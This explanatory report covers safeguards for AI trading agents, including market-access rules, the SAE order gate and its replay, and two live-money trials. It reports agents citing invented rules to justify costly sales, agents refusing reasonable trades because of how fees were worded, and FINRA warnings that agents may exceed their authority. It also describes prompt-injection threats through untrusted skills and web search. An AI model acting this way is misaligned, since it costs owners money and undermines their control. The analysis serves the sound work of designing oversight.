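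During a halt, the parent should keep enforcing its existing rule against selling more shares than the account holds, rather than allow all sales. Short positions made up about 47% of Knight's unwanted positions by value, and a block on purchases alone would not have prevented them.

The owner also needs a way to halt trading without relying on the parent, since the parent may be at fault. The simplest way is to revoke the parent's key on the broker's website. This also prevents the parent from selling, which is another reason to keep protective stops with the broker.

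By the earlier estimate, a false alarm that delays the XMPL purchase by an hour would typically change its cost by only about $74, in either direction, so the owner can set sensitive triggers. A firm that continuously quotes prices to other traders has more to lose from an unnecessary halt, but it can also lose money much faster if it doesn't stop.

### A customer's parent has no such duty

The rule and the parent differ in who is responsible for the checks. The rule applies to brokers and dealers, so a private customer who runs a parent at home can leave out every check in the table without breaking the rule. Since the broker must keep direct and exclusive control of its financial checks, it can't count the customer's gate as one of them, however good that gate is.

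The two gates also protect different people. The SEC adopted the rule to keep brokers from endangering their own finances, other traders or the financial system. A broker can meet that aim and still let a customer lose the whole $100,000 in the account, as long as the customer can pay for the trades. Only the owner has a reason to limit XMPL to 10%, and the broker might not offer such a limit.

The rule applies only to securities, so it doesn't cover some markets where agents trade, such as exchanges that list only cryptocurrencies that aren't securities.

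If a trading firm is itself a broker-dealer with market access, its order gate is part of the controls that the law requires. The firm may buy the gate from a software company, but it has to set the limits itself and be able to explain them.

### More detailed rules in the European Union

The EU's MiFID II directive and its Delegated Regulation 2017/589 cover investment firms that use algorithmic trading, in which a computer decides details such as an order's timing, price or quantity with little or no human involvement. The regulation is more specific than the US rule. It requires limits on price, order value, order volume and the number of messages a firm sends. It also addresses a failure much like Knight's by requiring firms to limit how many times a strategy can repeat automatically. Once the strategy reaches that number, a designated member of staff has to re-enable it.

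The EU also explicitly requires a kill function that lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every venue. The US rule has no such clause, and the SEC derived the need for halt procedures from the general duty to manage risk. EU firms must generate real-time alerts within five seconds of a relevant event, in addition to running the checks that block orders. If a firm gives clients direct electronic access to a market, their orders must pass through controls that only the firm can set. As in the US, these duties fall on firms, not on private customers trading through ordinary brokerage accounts.

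### What US officials have said about AI agents

The market access rule is still in force. In June 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed amending it as part of a package mainly intended to remove Rule 611, which stops exchanges from ignoring better prices elsewhere. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026) describes the change to the market access rule as a conforming amendment, which removes references to rules that would no longer exist. The checks on orders would therefore remain. Gayed (2026), in *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges*, reports that a senior SEC official expects Rule 611 to end in the first quarter of 2027.

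On June 23, a group of House Democrats led by Foster and Sherman (2026) sent the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, 13 questions about AI agents. They asked whether the SEC had required or recommended transaction logs, approval of trades, or limits on funding, positions and order sizes. They also asked about prompt injection, the liability of AI developers, and whether a broker's duties change when a customer uses another company's agent.

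The letter doesn't mention the market access rule, which already settles part of the question about limits. The rule requires a firm with market access to have credit thresholds and checks on order size, whether or not an agent is involved. The letter notes that brokers' disclosures deny any control or supervision of the agents. Such a disclaimer may affect who pays for a bad trade, but it can't remove the duty to check the order. Whether the agent misunderstood its owner or acted on a false story remains an open question, because the rule doesn't require the broker to ask.

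The lawmakers asked for answers by July 31. As of August 13, elmerdata.ai had found no public reply (*Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, blog post, 2026). Atkins generally favours flexibility towards new technology. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, he cited the room that an earlier chairman gave electronic trading systems to develop in the 1990s. In October 2026 the SEC announced closer scrutiny of financial firms' use of AI, but its aim was to protect against cyberattacks, according to Law360's *SEC To Check Firms' Preparedness For AI Cyberattacks*.

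FINRA has given more practical guidance, though mainly about agents that brokers use in their own work. In December 2025 it warned that agents may exceed their authority and that their decisions can be hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider monitoring agents' access, recording their actions, restricting their behaviour and deciding where a person should be involved.

The next annual report, published on December 7, 2026, went further. According to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026), FINRA's suggested safeguards include detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no reach into systems for trading, payments or account changes. It is unclear whether an agent that can only propose orders to a parent has "reach" into a trading system. A broker could argue that only the parent does, but if the parent submits small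 orders automatically, the agent's proposals still lead to trades that no person has reviewed. A cautious broker could have its agents draft orders and its staff submit them.

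## Survivability-Aware Execution: a formal order check and its test on market data

The US market access rule makes brokers limit a customer's orders, but the broker doesn't know what the customer wanted the agent to do. In March 2026 Borjigin and others proposed Survivability-Aware Execution (SAE), a gate that checks the agent's orders against a written statement of what the customer wants. The gate also tightens its limits when the market, the account or the agent's software looks risky. They designed it for agents that trade cryptocurrency from the user's own computer, often with add-ons, called skills, written by other people.

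The survey *Agentic Trading* found that papers on trading agents often mention safety layers outside the model but rarely specify them in enough detail to reproduce. SAE gives more detail, including named fields, default settings and a test on historical prices.

Two of the authors have a commercial interest in the subject. Ben Bilski co-founded True Labs, which develops an AI-driven cryptocurrency exchange, and Igor Stadnyk is on its team, according to Sikder (2025), *Former NAGA CEO Leads $10M True Labs Seed for AI Crypto Trading*. Bilski also heads True AI, which offers customers autonomous trading and is now open to the public, according to FX News Group's *Ben Bilski’s True AI goes live, raising $30M @ $250M valuation*.

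### The request, the decision and the written policy

SAE sits between the agent and the program that sends orders to the exchange. For each order, it receives the agent's request and a context that describes the account and the market. It then allows, limits or blocks the order. Limiting an order means replacing it with a smaller or safer one.

In one example, an agent tries to buy bitcoin perpetual futures, which are contracts that follow the price of bitcoin and never expire. Traders put up collateral and can hold positions worth several times as much, a multiple called leverage. The order specifies leverage of 5, half of the agent's normal size allowance, and slippage (a price worse than expected) of up to 0.8%. Because the market is extremely volatile and the request comes from a skill of doubtful origin, SAE cuts the leverage to 1, the size to 20% of the allowance and the slippage limit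 to 0.3%, and makes the agent wait 120 seconds before it trades again.

The owner's written policy has four parts:

- T lists the permitted tools, exchanges, instruments and accounts.
- R sets the budgets, which are caps on leverage, notional, slippage, order rate and holding time.
- M describes market states that call for stricter rules, such as extreme volatility.
- U describes account states that do the same, such as a shortage of spare collateral.

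In a strained state, SAE can accept only orders that reduce a position. It checks its rules in order and applies the first match, so an owner has to put the strictest rules first.

The XMPL gate has fixed caps, whereas SAE recalculates its caps for each order:

budget = default budget × market factor × account factor × trust factor

With the default settings, the leverage cap is 3 in a calm market, 2 in a volatile one and 1 in an extreme one. The trust factor falls if a skill has a doubtful origin or dangerous permissions, or if a monitor flags possible prompt injection. In an example from Borjigin and colleagues, an extreme market and an injection alert reduce the cap to 3 × 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.5, which SAE raises to 1, the lowest leverage it uses in practice. The alert has no effect on leverage here, because the extreme market alone would have produced a cap of 1, but it reduces the size allowance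 from 50% of the default to 20%.

The trust factor also needs a reliable source. In SAE's order format, the agent's own request can include a tool's origin, so a misled agent could describe a malicious skill as trustworthy. A parent should look up the origin in its own records, as the XMPL gate does with prices and holdings.

Borjigin and colleagues also offer SAE as a skill that users can install. The skill protects the account only if the program that holds the exchange key refuses every order that hasn't passed the check. An owner with a sealed agent can ensure this by running the check in the parent.

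### The delegation gap

Borjigin and colleagues put a number on the danger of a key that permits more than the owner wants. Their measure, the delegation gap, is the expected loss from actions that the system can execute but the operator didn't intend:

delegation gap = E[loss(a) × out(a)]

Here *a* is an executed action, out(*a*) is 1 if the action falls outside the written policy and 0 otherwise, and E is the expected value. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each day of placing an order outside its policy, and such an order loses $3,000 on average. The delegation gap is then $30 a day. A gate can halve it by stopping half of those orders or by letting them all through at half the size.

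A policy that permits everything has a delegation gap of zero, however dangerous the agent is. A purchase based on a false news story also adds nothing to the gap if it stays within the caps.

### Projection and the one-step bound

The budget B defines a set of permitted actions, F(B). When a request falls outside this set, SAE replaces it with the closest action inside, a step called projection:

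a_eff = the action a in F(B) with the smallest distance D(a, a_req)

The request is a_req, and a_eff is the action that SAE carries out. For leverage alone, the formula reduces to:

effective leverage = min(requested leverage, leverage cap)

If the cap is 2, a request for 5 becomes 2 and a request for 1.5 stays as it is. When leverage, size and slippage each have their own cap, the gate can cut each one separately.

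A cap on a total is harder to apply, because the closest permitted action depends on how the gate measures distance. Suppose an agent submits orders for $30,000 of bitcoin and $20,000 of ether, and the gate projects them together onto a combined cap of $20,000. By straight-line distance, the closest permitted pair is $15,000 of bitcoin and $5,000 of ether, which changes the ratio from 3:2 to 3:1. Multiplying both orders by 0.4 would preserve the original ratio, giving $12,000 and $8,000.

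SAE's mathematical guarantee covers one step, the time from one decision to the next. Let *e* be the exposure that an action creates, ℓ(*e*) the loss in that step, and ℓ(0) the loss if the agent does nothing. Assume that each extra dollar of exposure adds at most L dollars of loss. If the gate keeps the exposure within B, then:

ℓ(e) − ℓ(0) ≤ L × B

Suppose an owner has $10,000 of collateral and a leverage cap of 2, so B is $20,000. The agent asks for a $50,000 position in bitcoin, and the gate cuts it to $20,000. If the price can fall by at most 10% before the next decision, L is 0.10 and the position can lose at most $2,000. The $50,000 position could have lost up to $5,000.

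The gate enforces B, but nothing enforces L. If the price falls by 12%, the owner loses $2,400. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) gives the example of a trader with $1,000 of collateral and a $10,000 position, which the exchange intends to close after a 9% fall. If the price drops 12% between two updates, the exchange closes the position too late, and the loss is $1,200, which is $200 more than the collateral. L also has to cover fees and slippage, which rise when markets are under stress.

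As in the XMPL gate, the exposure has to include existing positions and waiting orders. Counting them needn't block much legitimate trading. In *TradeGauntlet*, the stricter gate, which caps total waiting orders, reduced the two-sided trading of one model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, by about 15% in a simulated market. The cap caused only 9 of the 89 refusals, and most came from a limit on how many price levels the model could quote at once.

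Even a correct bound resets at every step, so it doesn't stop losses from accumulating. A gate that allows a loss of 1% every 15 minutes would let an account that trades around the clock lose about 62% in a day. The owner therefore still needs the parent's halt on new purchases after a set loss, measured over a day or a week.

Research on reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error, offers a stronger standard. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) requires every permitted action to lead only to states in which another safe action exists. A system that starts in a safe state can then remain safe to the end of the run. SAE's bound doesn't provide this, since a position can be within budget when the agent opens it and impossible to sell an hour later. The stronger guarantee requires a model that covers all the relevant ways the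 environment might behave, which is much easier to build for a robot arm than for a cryptocurrency market.

### Reducing an order or refusing it

The gate in the XMPL example rejects an order for 300 shares and returns a message that the agent can buy 199. SAE would normally reduce the order itself. For a single purchase the difference is small, because buying 199 shares is the same bet at a smaller size.

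Reducing an order can leave the owner with more risk if the order was a hedge, a trade that offsets the risk of another position. Suppose an owner holds $50,000 of bitcoin, and the agent tries to protect it by selling $50,000 of bitcoin futures short. With the full hedge, a 10% fall in the price costs the owner nothing apart from fees. If the gate cuts the hedge to $20,000, the same fall costs $3,000.

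SAE's own mathematics allows a reduced order to lose more than the requested one. Borjigin and colleagues derive a second inequality, which limits the extra loss to L times the amount that the gate removed. They present it as a link between projection and smaller losses, but it only limits how much worse the reduced order can be. In the hedge example, the gate removed $30,000 and L is 0.10, so the extra loss of $3,000 is exactly the maximum.

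Refusing the hedge would have been even worse, losing $5,000. The problem is that the cap is based only on the size of the order, not on what the account already holds. A gate should let through orders that reduce the account's overall risk, much as Zhang and Li never let a value cap block an order that closes an option position.

Trades with several parts need a different remedy. An agent that expects ether to do better than bitcoin might buy $20,000 of ether and sell $20,000 of bitcoin short. If the ether order fills and the gate then cuts the bitcoin order to $5,000, the owner is left with an unintended $15,000 bet on the whole market. Refusing the bitcoin order would leave a $20,000 bet. The gate should check both orders before it sends either, and scale them by the same factor or refuse the whole trade. The same applies to options trades with several legs.

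Reducing an order is also a poor response to a gross error. If an owner usually buys 20 shares and the agent asks for 2,000, the likely causes are a bug or an attack. A gate that cuts the order to the maximum still makes the largest bad purchase the owner allows. Refusing the order prevents the purchase and gives the owner a reason to investigate. The market access rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires brokers to enforce their credit and capital thresholds "by rejecting orders". A customer's parent can still reduce an order before it reaches the broker.

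Krasowski and colleagues compared similar choices on a balancing pendulum and a simulated quadrotor. On average, replacing an unsafe action with a different safe one worked better than moving it to the nearest safe one. The tests used programs learning to control machines, so they are weak evidence about trading, but they show that the nearest permitted action isn't always the best substitute.

An owner could sensibly let the gate reduce a single new purchase that is slightly over the cap and refuse anything more than, say, twice the cap.

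### What the replay measured

Borjigin and colleagues tested SAE on Binance's bitcoin and ether perpetual futures, using prices at 15-minute intervals from September 1 to December 1, 2025. A simulated agent placed ordinary orders, and a program mixed in attacks. These included orders with too much leverage, orders on a forbidden exchange, floods of orders, rapid switches between buying and selling, and new risks taken when the account was already under strain.

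The table compares five versions. Maximum drawdown is the largest fall in the account's value from a peak to a later low. The last column is a relative measure of losses from actions outside the policy.

| Version | Maximum drawdown | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate orders blocked | Delegation-gap loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 46.4% | 100% | 0% | 0.647 |
| Ordinary fixed limits | 11.8% | 88.5% | 1.1% | 0.119 |
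| SAE budgets only | 3.3% | 76.0% | 0% | 0.021 |
| SAE budgets and waiting times | 3.6% | 75.9% | 0% | 0.026 |
| Full SAE, with trust scores | 3.2% | 72.8% | 0% | 0.019 |

Full SAE cut the drawdown by 93% but stopped only about a quarter of the attacks. The results differ because the attack score counts attempts, while drawdown measures money. Suppose 100 attacks would each lose $100. If a gate stops 27 of them and reduces the loss from the rest to $5 each, 73% of the attacks still succeed, but the total loss drops from $10,000 to $365. In the replay, likewise, full SAE reduced the rate of actions outside the policy only from 5.9% to 4.7%, but cut the losses from them by 97%.

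Borjigin and colleagues report that the gate usually caught plain violations of a cap or an allowlist. Most attacks that got through depended on timing, came when the market was near the boundary between two volatility levels, or looked permissible but did harm in context.

SAE tended to shrink doubtful orders instead of blocking them, which makes the absence of blocked orders less impressive. A gate that cut every order to 1% of its size would also block nothing and keep the drawdown tiny. Borjigin and colleagues don't report how much SAE shrank legitimate orders, so it's unknown how much SAE would reduce a good strategy's profits. The simulated account lost money on average both with full SAE and without any checks, and smaller trades reduce the losses of any strategy that loses money.

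### How much fixed limits achieve

The headline results compare full SAE with an agent that has no checks. The version with ordinary fixed limits had a leverage cap, a maximum position size, a stop-loss and a limit on the order rate, none of which depended on market conditions or trust. It still achieved 80% of full SAE's reduction in drawdown and 84% of its reduction in delegation-gap loss, but only 42% of its improvement against attacks.

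SAE's budgets further reduced the drawdown, from 11.8% to about 3%, but they may have done better only because they were tighter. To find out whether adjusting the caps helps, a researcher would need to compare SAE with a fixed cap that produces the same average exposure.

The trust scores added very little. The drawdown was 3.3% without them and 3.2% with them, and attack success fell by about three percentage points. That fall could easily be chance, because the significance level reported for the attack results implies only about 100 attempts per version, assuming equal numbers in each. An owner would get most of the benefit from fixed caps, and could then add a rule that lowers them in volatile markets, leaving trust scores for skills until later.

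The choice of settings may also have made SAE look more effective than it is. An automatic search tested each candidate on a full replay and accepted those that let through at most 80% of attacks and blocked at most 20% of legitimate orders. Unless the reported results come from months the search didn't use, the settings may fit this period better than later ones.

The average return and maximum drawdown published for full SAE are also hard to reconcile. The account lost an average of between 0.0017% and 0.0023% per step. At one step every 15 minutes, three months contain about 8,700 steps, so these losses would compound to between 14% and 18% of the account. A maximum drawdown can't be smaller than the total loss, but the reported drawdown is 3.2%. The replay may have used fewer steps, or the two figures may have been calculated on different bases. Until somebody explains the difference,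 the ranking of the versions is more believable than the exact percentages.

### What a 15-minute replay leaves out

The test period includes the largest wave of forced closures on record in cryptocurrency futures. On October 10, 2025, after a US tariff announcement, exchanges closed more than $19 billion of leveraged positions in about 1.6 million accounts within hours, according to *Where does the criticality live?* (Garcia Seuma, 2026). But the replay recorded no forced closures in any version, including the one without checks, so it couldn't show whether SAE prevents them. Forced closure is a central danger of leveraged trading.

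The data came in 15-minute intervals, which were too coarse to show what happened during the crash. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) examines closures on another exchange, Hyperliquid, between 21:16 and 21:21 UTC, all of which would fit inside one such interval. SAE's default waiting times of 60 and 120 seconds are also shorter than an interval, so they could affect only orders within the same one. This may be why adding them made almost no difference.

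The simulator estimated slippage from order size, but in a crash, slippage also depends on how many other traders are still willing to buy. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* (2025) reports that the quantity of bitcoin on offer at the best prices shrank by more than 90% on major exchanges on the day of the crash. A simulator that ignores this will greatly underestimate the slippage on an emergency sale. More frequent data would help only partly. *When Does Order Flow Matter?* (2026) uses minute-by-minute data on the 20 best price levels on each side of Binance's market, and notes that even this data can't show whether a particular order would have filled or how far it would have moved the price.

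SAE's changing limits also depend on recognising danger in time. By default, it measures volatility over the last 60 intervals, or 15 hours. Garcia Seuma studied seven crashes and found no reliable warning in the price before the two that followed sudden tariff news. In such a crash, the first fall comes while the calm-market cap of 3 still applies, and a 10% fall would cost 30% of the collateral before the gate could tighten the cap. The owner therefore has to choose a calm-market cap that would keep losses bearable in a crash.

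A gate also cannot control what the exchange does. When losing traders' collateral runs out, an exchange may close other customers' profitable positions to cover the shortfall, a practice called auto-deleveraging. On October 10 Hyperliquid closed $2.1 billion of positions this way in 12 minutes, according to Chitra. Some of them were hedges, and BitMEX (2026), itself an exchange, reports that the closures disrupted strategies designed to be market-neutral. These closures don't pass through the owner's gate, so the parent has to detect that half of a hedged trade is gone and decide what to do with the other half.

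As in *Broker Rails*, a program supplied the attacks, so the replay gives little evidence of how a real model would behave. A real attacker could also watch which orders get through and adjust the next ones, a possibility that Borjigin and colleagues leave for future work. The survey *Agentic Quantitative Trading* (2026) finds that most studies of how agents execute orders also rely on historical data or dry runs, with little testing in live markets.

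## Prediction Arena and DX Terminal Pro: mediated agents trading real money

The test of SAE used past prices and simulated attacks, with no money at stake. In early 2026, two projects let language models trade real money for weeks through a parent system that checked and carried out their trades. Prediction Arena gave six models accounts on prediction markets, and DX Terminal Pro let 3,505 agents trade joke cryptocurrencies with their owners' money. Both projects limited the agents mainly by giving them few tools. Neither paper demonstrates a sealed machine with no network access. Each project's operators wrote its paper, although anyone can check DX Terminal Pro's trades on a public blockchain.

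### How Prediction Arena's agents traded

A prediction market sells contracts on future events. A contract on the weather in Miami might pay $1 if tomorrow's high passes 80°F and nothing otherwise, so a price of 60 cents implies a chance of about 60%. Prediction Arena used two such markets: Kalshi, a US exchange, and Polymarket, where people trade with cryptocurrency. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*, reports that the investing app Public now lets customers' agents trade in prediction markets too.

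An orchestration program acts as the parent. Every 15 to 45 minutes, it collects prices, settlement rules, cash, positions and recent results, passes them to the model and carries out the trades the model requests. The model has tools to search the web, keep notes and trade, and on Polymarket it can also look for markets. It has no command line or file access, so it can't write a program or search the machine for a key.

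The agents are far from sealed because they use web search, which can leak their positions and bring in planted instructions. On Kalshi, though, the operators limited their trading to 29 series of contracts on subjects such as New York temperatures, US inflation and the Oscars.

Before each trade, the program checks that the account has enough cash for the trade and its fees, and that the model isn't spending more than 15% of the account's value on any one market. Buyers pay for these contracts in full, so an account can lose everything in it but can't go into debt.

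The 15% cap applies to what the model paid for a position, not its current value. In a $10,000 account, 2,500 contracts at 60 cents cost $1,500, which reaches the cap. If the price rises to 95 cents, the contracts are worth $2,375, or 22% of the account. The model can still spend another $131 on the same market, because the account has grown to $10,875 and the cap has risen to $1,631. The XMPL gate would block that purchase because it values holdings at the current price.

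The cap is expensive when a model is right. Suppose a model correctly puts the chance of an event at 90% when the contract costs 60 cents. The Kelly formula gives the stake that makes an account grow fastest in the long run:

share of the account to stake = (p − c) ÷ (1 − c)

Here *p* is the true chance and *c* is the price in dollars. The result is 0.30 ÷ 0.40, or 75% of the account, five times the 15% cap. But a model that stakes 75% on a mistaken estimate can lose most of its money in one trade. The operators describe the cap as a compromise, and the models were wrong often enough to justify it.

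A gate also has to account for how models sell on Kalshi. To exit a contract that pays if an event happens, a model buys the opposite contract, which pays if it doesn't. The exchange then pairs the two and pays out $1. A gate that halted all purchases after a loss, as the XMPL parent does, would stop the model from closing its positions. To avoid this, the gate would have to recognise a purchase of the opposite contract as an exit. Prediction Arena's cash check includes the $1 payout, so a model with little cash left can still close a position.

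### Two months of losses on Kalshi

From January 12 to March 9, 2026, six models each traded a $10,000 account on Kalshi with no human overruling their decisions, and all six lost money.

| Model | Trades | Final value | Return | Settled positions that made money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 (Zhipu AI) | 361 | $8,398 | -16.0% | 30.9% |
| Grok 4.20, test version (xAI) | 424 | $7,999 | -20.0% | 51.9% |
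| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 452 | $7,950 | -20.5% | 48.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 886 | $7,409 | -25.9% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 664 | $6,950 | -30.5% | 28.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (xAI) | 129 | $6,925 | -30.8% | 15.4% |

Together the accounts fell from $60,000 to about $45,600. The limits kept the losses inside the accounts but couldn't make trading profitable.

The models lost some of the money to trading costs. On these markets, the selling price is often 2 to 5 cents below the buying price. A model that buys at 50 cents and immediately sells at 48 loses 4%, before fees. The models closed between 51% and 83% of their positions before the event was decided, so they paid this cost often.

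The operators attribute the differences in returns mainly to how accurate each model's first prediction was in each market, but six accounts are too few to establish that. GLM-4.7 lost the least although under a third of its settled positions made money, while the test version of Grok 4.20 made money on more than half and still lost 20%. Grok had gained 10.9% on Kalshi in an earlier 23-day run, so an owner shouldn't conclude much from a few good weeks. Between 71% and 97% of each model's settled positions were on the weather, which makes the trial a poor guide to trading shares. All six models also now have more capable successors.

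The same models lost much less on Polymarket, an average of 1.1% between February 9 and March 9. The operators report an average loss of 22.6% on Kalshi over the same period, which is hard to reconcile with their other figures. The Kalshi accounts lost about 11% on average from February 14 to March 9, so a total loss of 22.6% would mean they lost almost 13% in the five days before that. The models chose their own markets on Polymarket, and one never traded there, so the smaller loss could be due to better choices, better prices or less trading.

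Models that did more research didn't get better results, which suggests that giving an agent more to read won't by itself make its trades profitable. But every model in the trial had web search, so the trial didn't test whether an owner could remove it without hurting results.

### Losses that the 15% cap allowed

On February 11 the Grok 4.20 account fell from $10,196 to $9,279 in about five and a half hours, because several related positions settled against it at once. The 15% cap applied to each market separately, so a model could put 15% of the account into each of six contracts on temperatures in different cities and have 90% of it depend on one weather system. The operators plan to add checks on how closely positions are related. A second cap on the total held in positions of the same kind would be simpler.

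Losses within the cap can also add up, as they can under SAE's one-step bound. All six accounts in the trial ended more than 15% down, so a halt at a 15% loss would have stopped every one. Ignoring the cost of closing open positions, it would have left about $51,000 instead of $45,600 and saved over a third of the money lost.

Live orders often went unfilled because nobody would trade at the model's price. The operators say this makes it hard to give a model feedback when its decision was right but the order couldn't fill. A parent should at least report "refused" and "unfilled" as different outcomes, or the model may take a lack of willing traders as a sign that its idea was wrong.

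### Vaults and a choice of three actions

DXRG (2026) announced DX Terminal Pro in February as a 21-day contest among memecoins, cryptocurrencies that usually start as jokes and have no business behind them. Only agents could trade the coins. At set intervals, the contest eliminated the coin with the lowest market value and used the money in that coin's trading pool to buy the leading coin. This continued until one coin was left. Within days of the launch, more than 1,500 people had deposited over $6.1 million, according to a later DXRG (2026) release.

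*Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 3,505 agents traded 12 coins and produced about $20 million in volume. Fees were 2.3% per swap, or about $460,000 in total. A coin therefore had to rise by 4.8% for an agent to break even after buying and selling it.

Each owner's money was in a vault, a program on the Base blockchain that holds funds and enforces rules about who can move them. About every five minutes, the operators' system filled in a prompt with prices, the vault's holdings, the owner's settings and the agent's recent decisions. It sent this to Qwen3-235B, the open-weight model that every agent used. The model had to answer with exactly one tool call: buy, sell or record an observation.

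Agents ran this cycle 7.5 million times and produced about 300,000 actions on the blockchain, so they traded in at most one cycle in 25. Allowing one call per cycle also limits the damage from a fault, because a faulty agent can't make more than about 15 trades an hour.

Because of this restriction, an agent switching from one coin to another had to sell in one cycle and buy in the next, about five minutes later. In the meantime it held ETH, the cryptocurrency in which owners made their deposits, and the price of the second coin could rise before the agent bought it.

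The agents had only these three tools, so they couldn't search the web, and their prompt contained no news. Outsiders therefore had much less opportunity to plant instructions than in Prediction Arena. An owner could still write a poor strategy, and the operators could still describe the market badly.

### Hard limits and limits in the prompt

A policy layer outside the model checked each call. It rejected malformed requests and any trade that involved a coin not on the list, exceeded the balance or broke the vault's limits. The owner set two of those limits, capping each trade at 5% to 100% of the available money and slippage at 0.1% to 50%. At the loosest settings, an agent could spend everything at a price 50% worse than expected, so hard limits like these protect only owners who choose strict values.

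Other limits appeared only as instructions in the prompt. Agents were supposed to wait about 40 minutes before buying back a coin they had sold, and about 20 minutes between purchases of the same coin. A program could have enforced both waits, with an exception for trades the owner explicitly ordered.

That matters because of fees. An agent that swapped its whole balance back and forth would lose half of it in 30 swaps, or two hours at 15 trades an hour, even if prices never moved. If it swapped only 5% of its balance each time, 30 swaps would cost it about 3%.

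### A key that could trade but not withdraw

The operators' system signed trades with a key that had a restricted role in the vault. The key could swap one token for another, but it couldn't withdraw money, change the owner's settings or strategy, transfer ownership or call other programs on the blockchain.

The vault itself blocked these operations no matter who held the key. This protected owners from both outside thieves and the operators, who ran the parent. The off-chain checks did not provide this protection, because a thief with the key could send swaps directly to the vault.

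Even with the role restricted, a thief with a stolen key could waste an owner's money on fees and bad swaps. In a market open to everyone, the thief could also profit by buying a thinly traded coin and then making the vaults buy the thief's holdings at a higher price.

Owners could pause their agents, close the vault or order an emergency sale, but they couldn't choose individual trades. DXRG told owners they could withdraw their capital at any time, but according to Barton and colleagues, owners could withdraw only ETH the agent hadn't spent. Any coins the agent had bought had to be sold first, at whatever price the market offered.

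The owners' settings and strategies were public on the blockchain, so everyone had a reliable record of what each owner had asked for. But rivals could also read an instruction such as "sell if the coin falls 20%" and plan around it. A fund that worries about leaking a few bits of information through its orders couldn't make its instructions public like this.

### What the 99.9% settlement figure counts

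Barton and colleagues report that 99.9% of valid transactions settled. The figure covers only trades that passed the policy checks and went to the blockchain, so it leaves out every call the gate rejected. If agents proposed 1,000 trades, the gate rejected 200, and 799 of the other 800 settled, the settlement rate would be 99.9%, although only 79.9% of the proposed trades had settled. The paper says the operators counted rejections separately but doesn't give the number.

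The figure therefore shows that approved trades reliably reached the blockchain, but not how often the model proposed a valid trade, followed its owner's wishes or made money.

The paper also reports 99.9% for a separate internal test in which models had to construct a correct swap. Claude 4 succeeded 87% of the time and Claude 4.6 96%. Adding prompts and checks like those in DX Terminal Pro raised the rate to 99.9%. The surrounding program could therefore prevent most of the errors that remained after the model upgrade. A different model traded in the contest, and the test didn't measure profit.

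### Errors that came from the prompt's wording

Before the launch, the operators revised the prompt 24 times in about three weeks. They ran groups of about 2,000 agents in a test environment and replayed 3,000 recorded situations with different prompts. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, classified 4,900 samples of the agents' reasoning. The failures described in this part come from those pre-launch tests.

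In 57% of decisions to sell, the agent cited a rule that didn't exist, such as "Rule A" or "Hierarchy rule #2". The prompt included the agent's previous decisions, which may have helped these rules persist. If an agent writes that Rule A required a sale, it can read that note five minutes later and treat the rule as established. Each sale based on such a rule costs another 2.3%.

The operators removed legal-sounding wording, told agents to treat past decisions as context rather than precedent, and forbade invented rules. The rate fell to 3%. Some of that drop may reflect a change in what the agents wrote rather than what they did, because the new prompt told them not to name such rules and the classifier looked for them in the agents' reasoning. A stronger test would compare the agents' sales before and after the change.

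The clearest experiment tested the position of one sentence in the prompt, "Every trade costs 2.3% in fees." When it was in the eighth paragraph, agents mentioned fees in 3% of their reasoning samples. The operators moved it to the first paragraph without changing the wording, the model or the market, and the share rose to 74%. Many agents then became reluctant to trade. Fees were the main reason in 32.5% of the cycles in which agents chose only to observe. Placing the fee next to a statement that coins typically moved 10% to 50% a day cut that share to under 10%.

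The second version may not have served owners better. A coin that moves 30% a day can fall as well as rise, and the size of its moves doesn't help an agent predict their direction. More trading also produced more fees for the protocol, which took 2.0 of the 2.3 percentage points. An owner who uses somebody else's parent should ask which company wrote the prompt and how it makes money.

Agents also treated numerical limits as targets. To slow them down, the operators set a minimum share of cycles for observing, which differed by activity setting. Agents on the highest activity setting then traded in 8.3% of cycles, less than the 10.7% for those on the middle setting. Replacing the figures with comparative wording put the settings back in the right order. Some agents read "allocate up to 33%" as an instruction to hold equal thirds, and kept trading to restore the balance.

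The XMPL agent can read its 10% cap, so it could make the same mistake and buy $10,000 of every company it likes. The agent may not need the exact number, even though the gate does. Its owner could describe a normal position in words and let the agent learn the cap only when an order exceeds it, though the gate would then refuse a few more orders. The owner can also check whether most positions are just under the cap.

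The order of instructions also mattered. In one version, the rule giving priority to an owner's urgent orders came after the general advice to trade slowly, and the earlier advice still blocked the agent in 68.6% of observations. The operators fixed this by putting the priority rule first.

### Thousands of sales after a misread payout

The most dramatic failure happened in a pre-launch test, when the price of a coin called DOGPANTS crashed as its elimination from the contest approached. Holders of an eliminated coin shared compensation from a reserve. The prompt described the crash more prominently than the compensation, and agents placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours.

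Suppose a holding has fallen to $40 and the compensation will be worth $60. An agent that sells gets $39.08 after the fee, instead of the $60 it would get by waiting. Every such sale could be within the agent's authority and pass a perfect order gate. The mistake came from how the parent presented a fact it had.

The operators rewrote the passage to put the payout before the price, without telling agents what to do. Among the affected test agents, the share of money invested in coins later rose from 42.9% to 78.0%, which suggests that they stopped pulling out of coins. Barton and colleagues treat the rise as an improvement, but investing more isn't a benefit in itself, and an owner might have done better with more of the money in ETH.

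A parent that serves many agents can detect when they all do the same thing. In this test, they averaged a sell order every 2.2 seconds. Blocking the sales would be risky, since the agents might be right to sell. The parent could instead alert a person, who would compare the prompt with the contest's rules.

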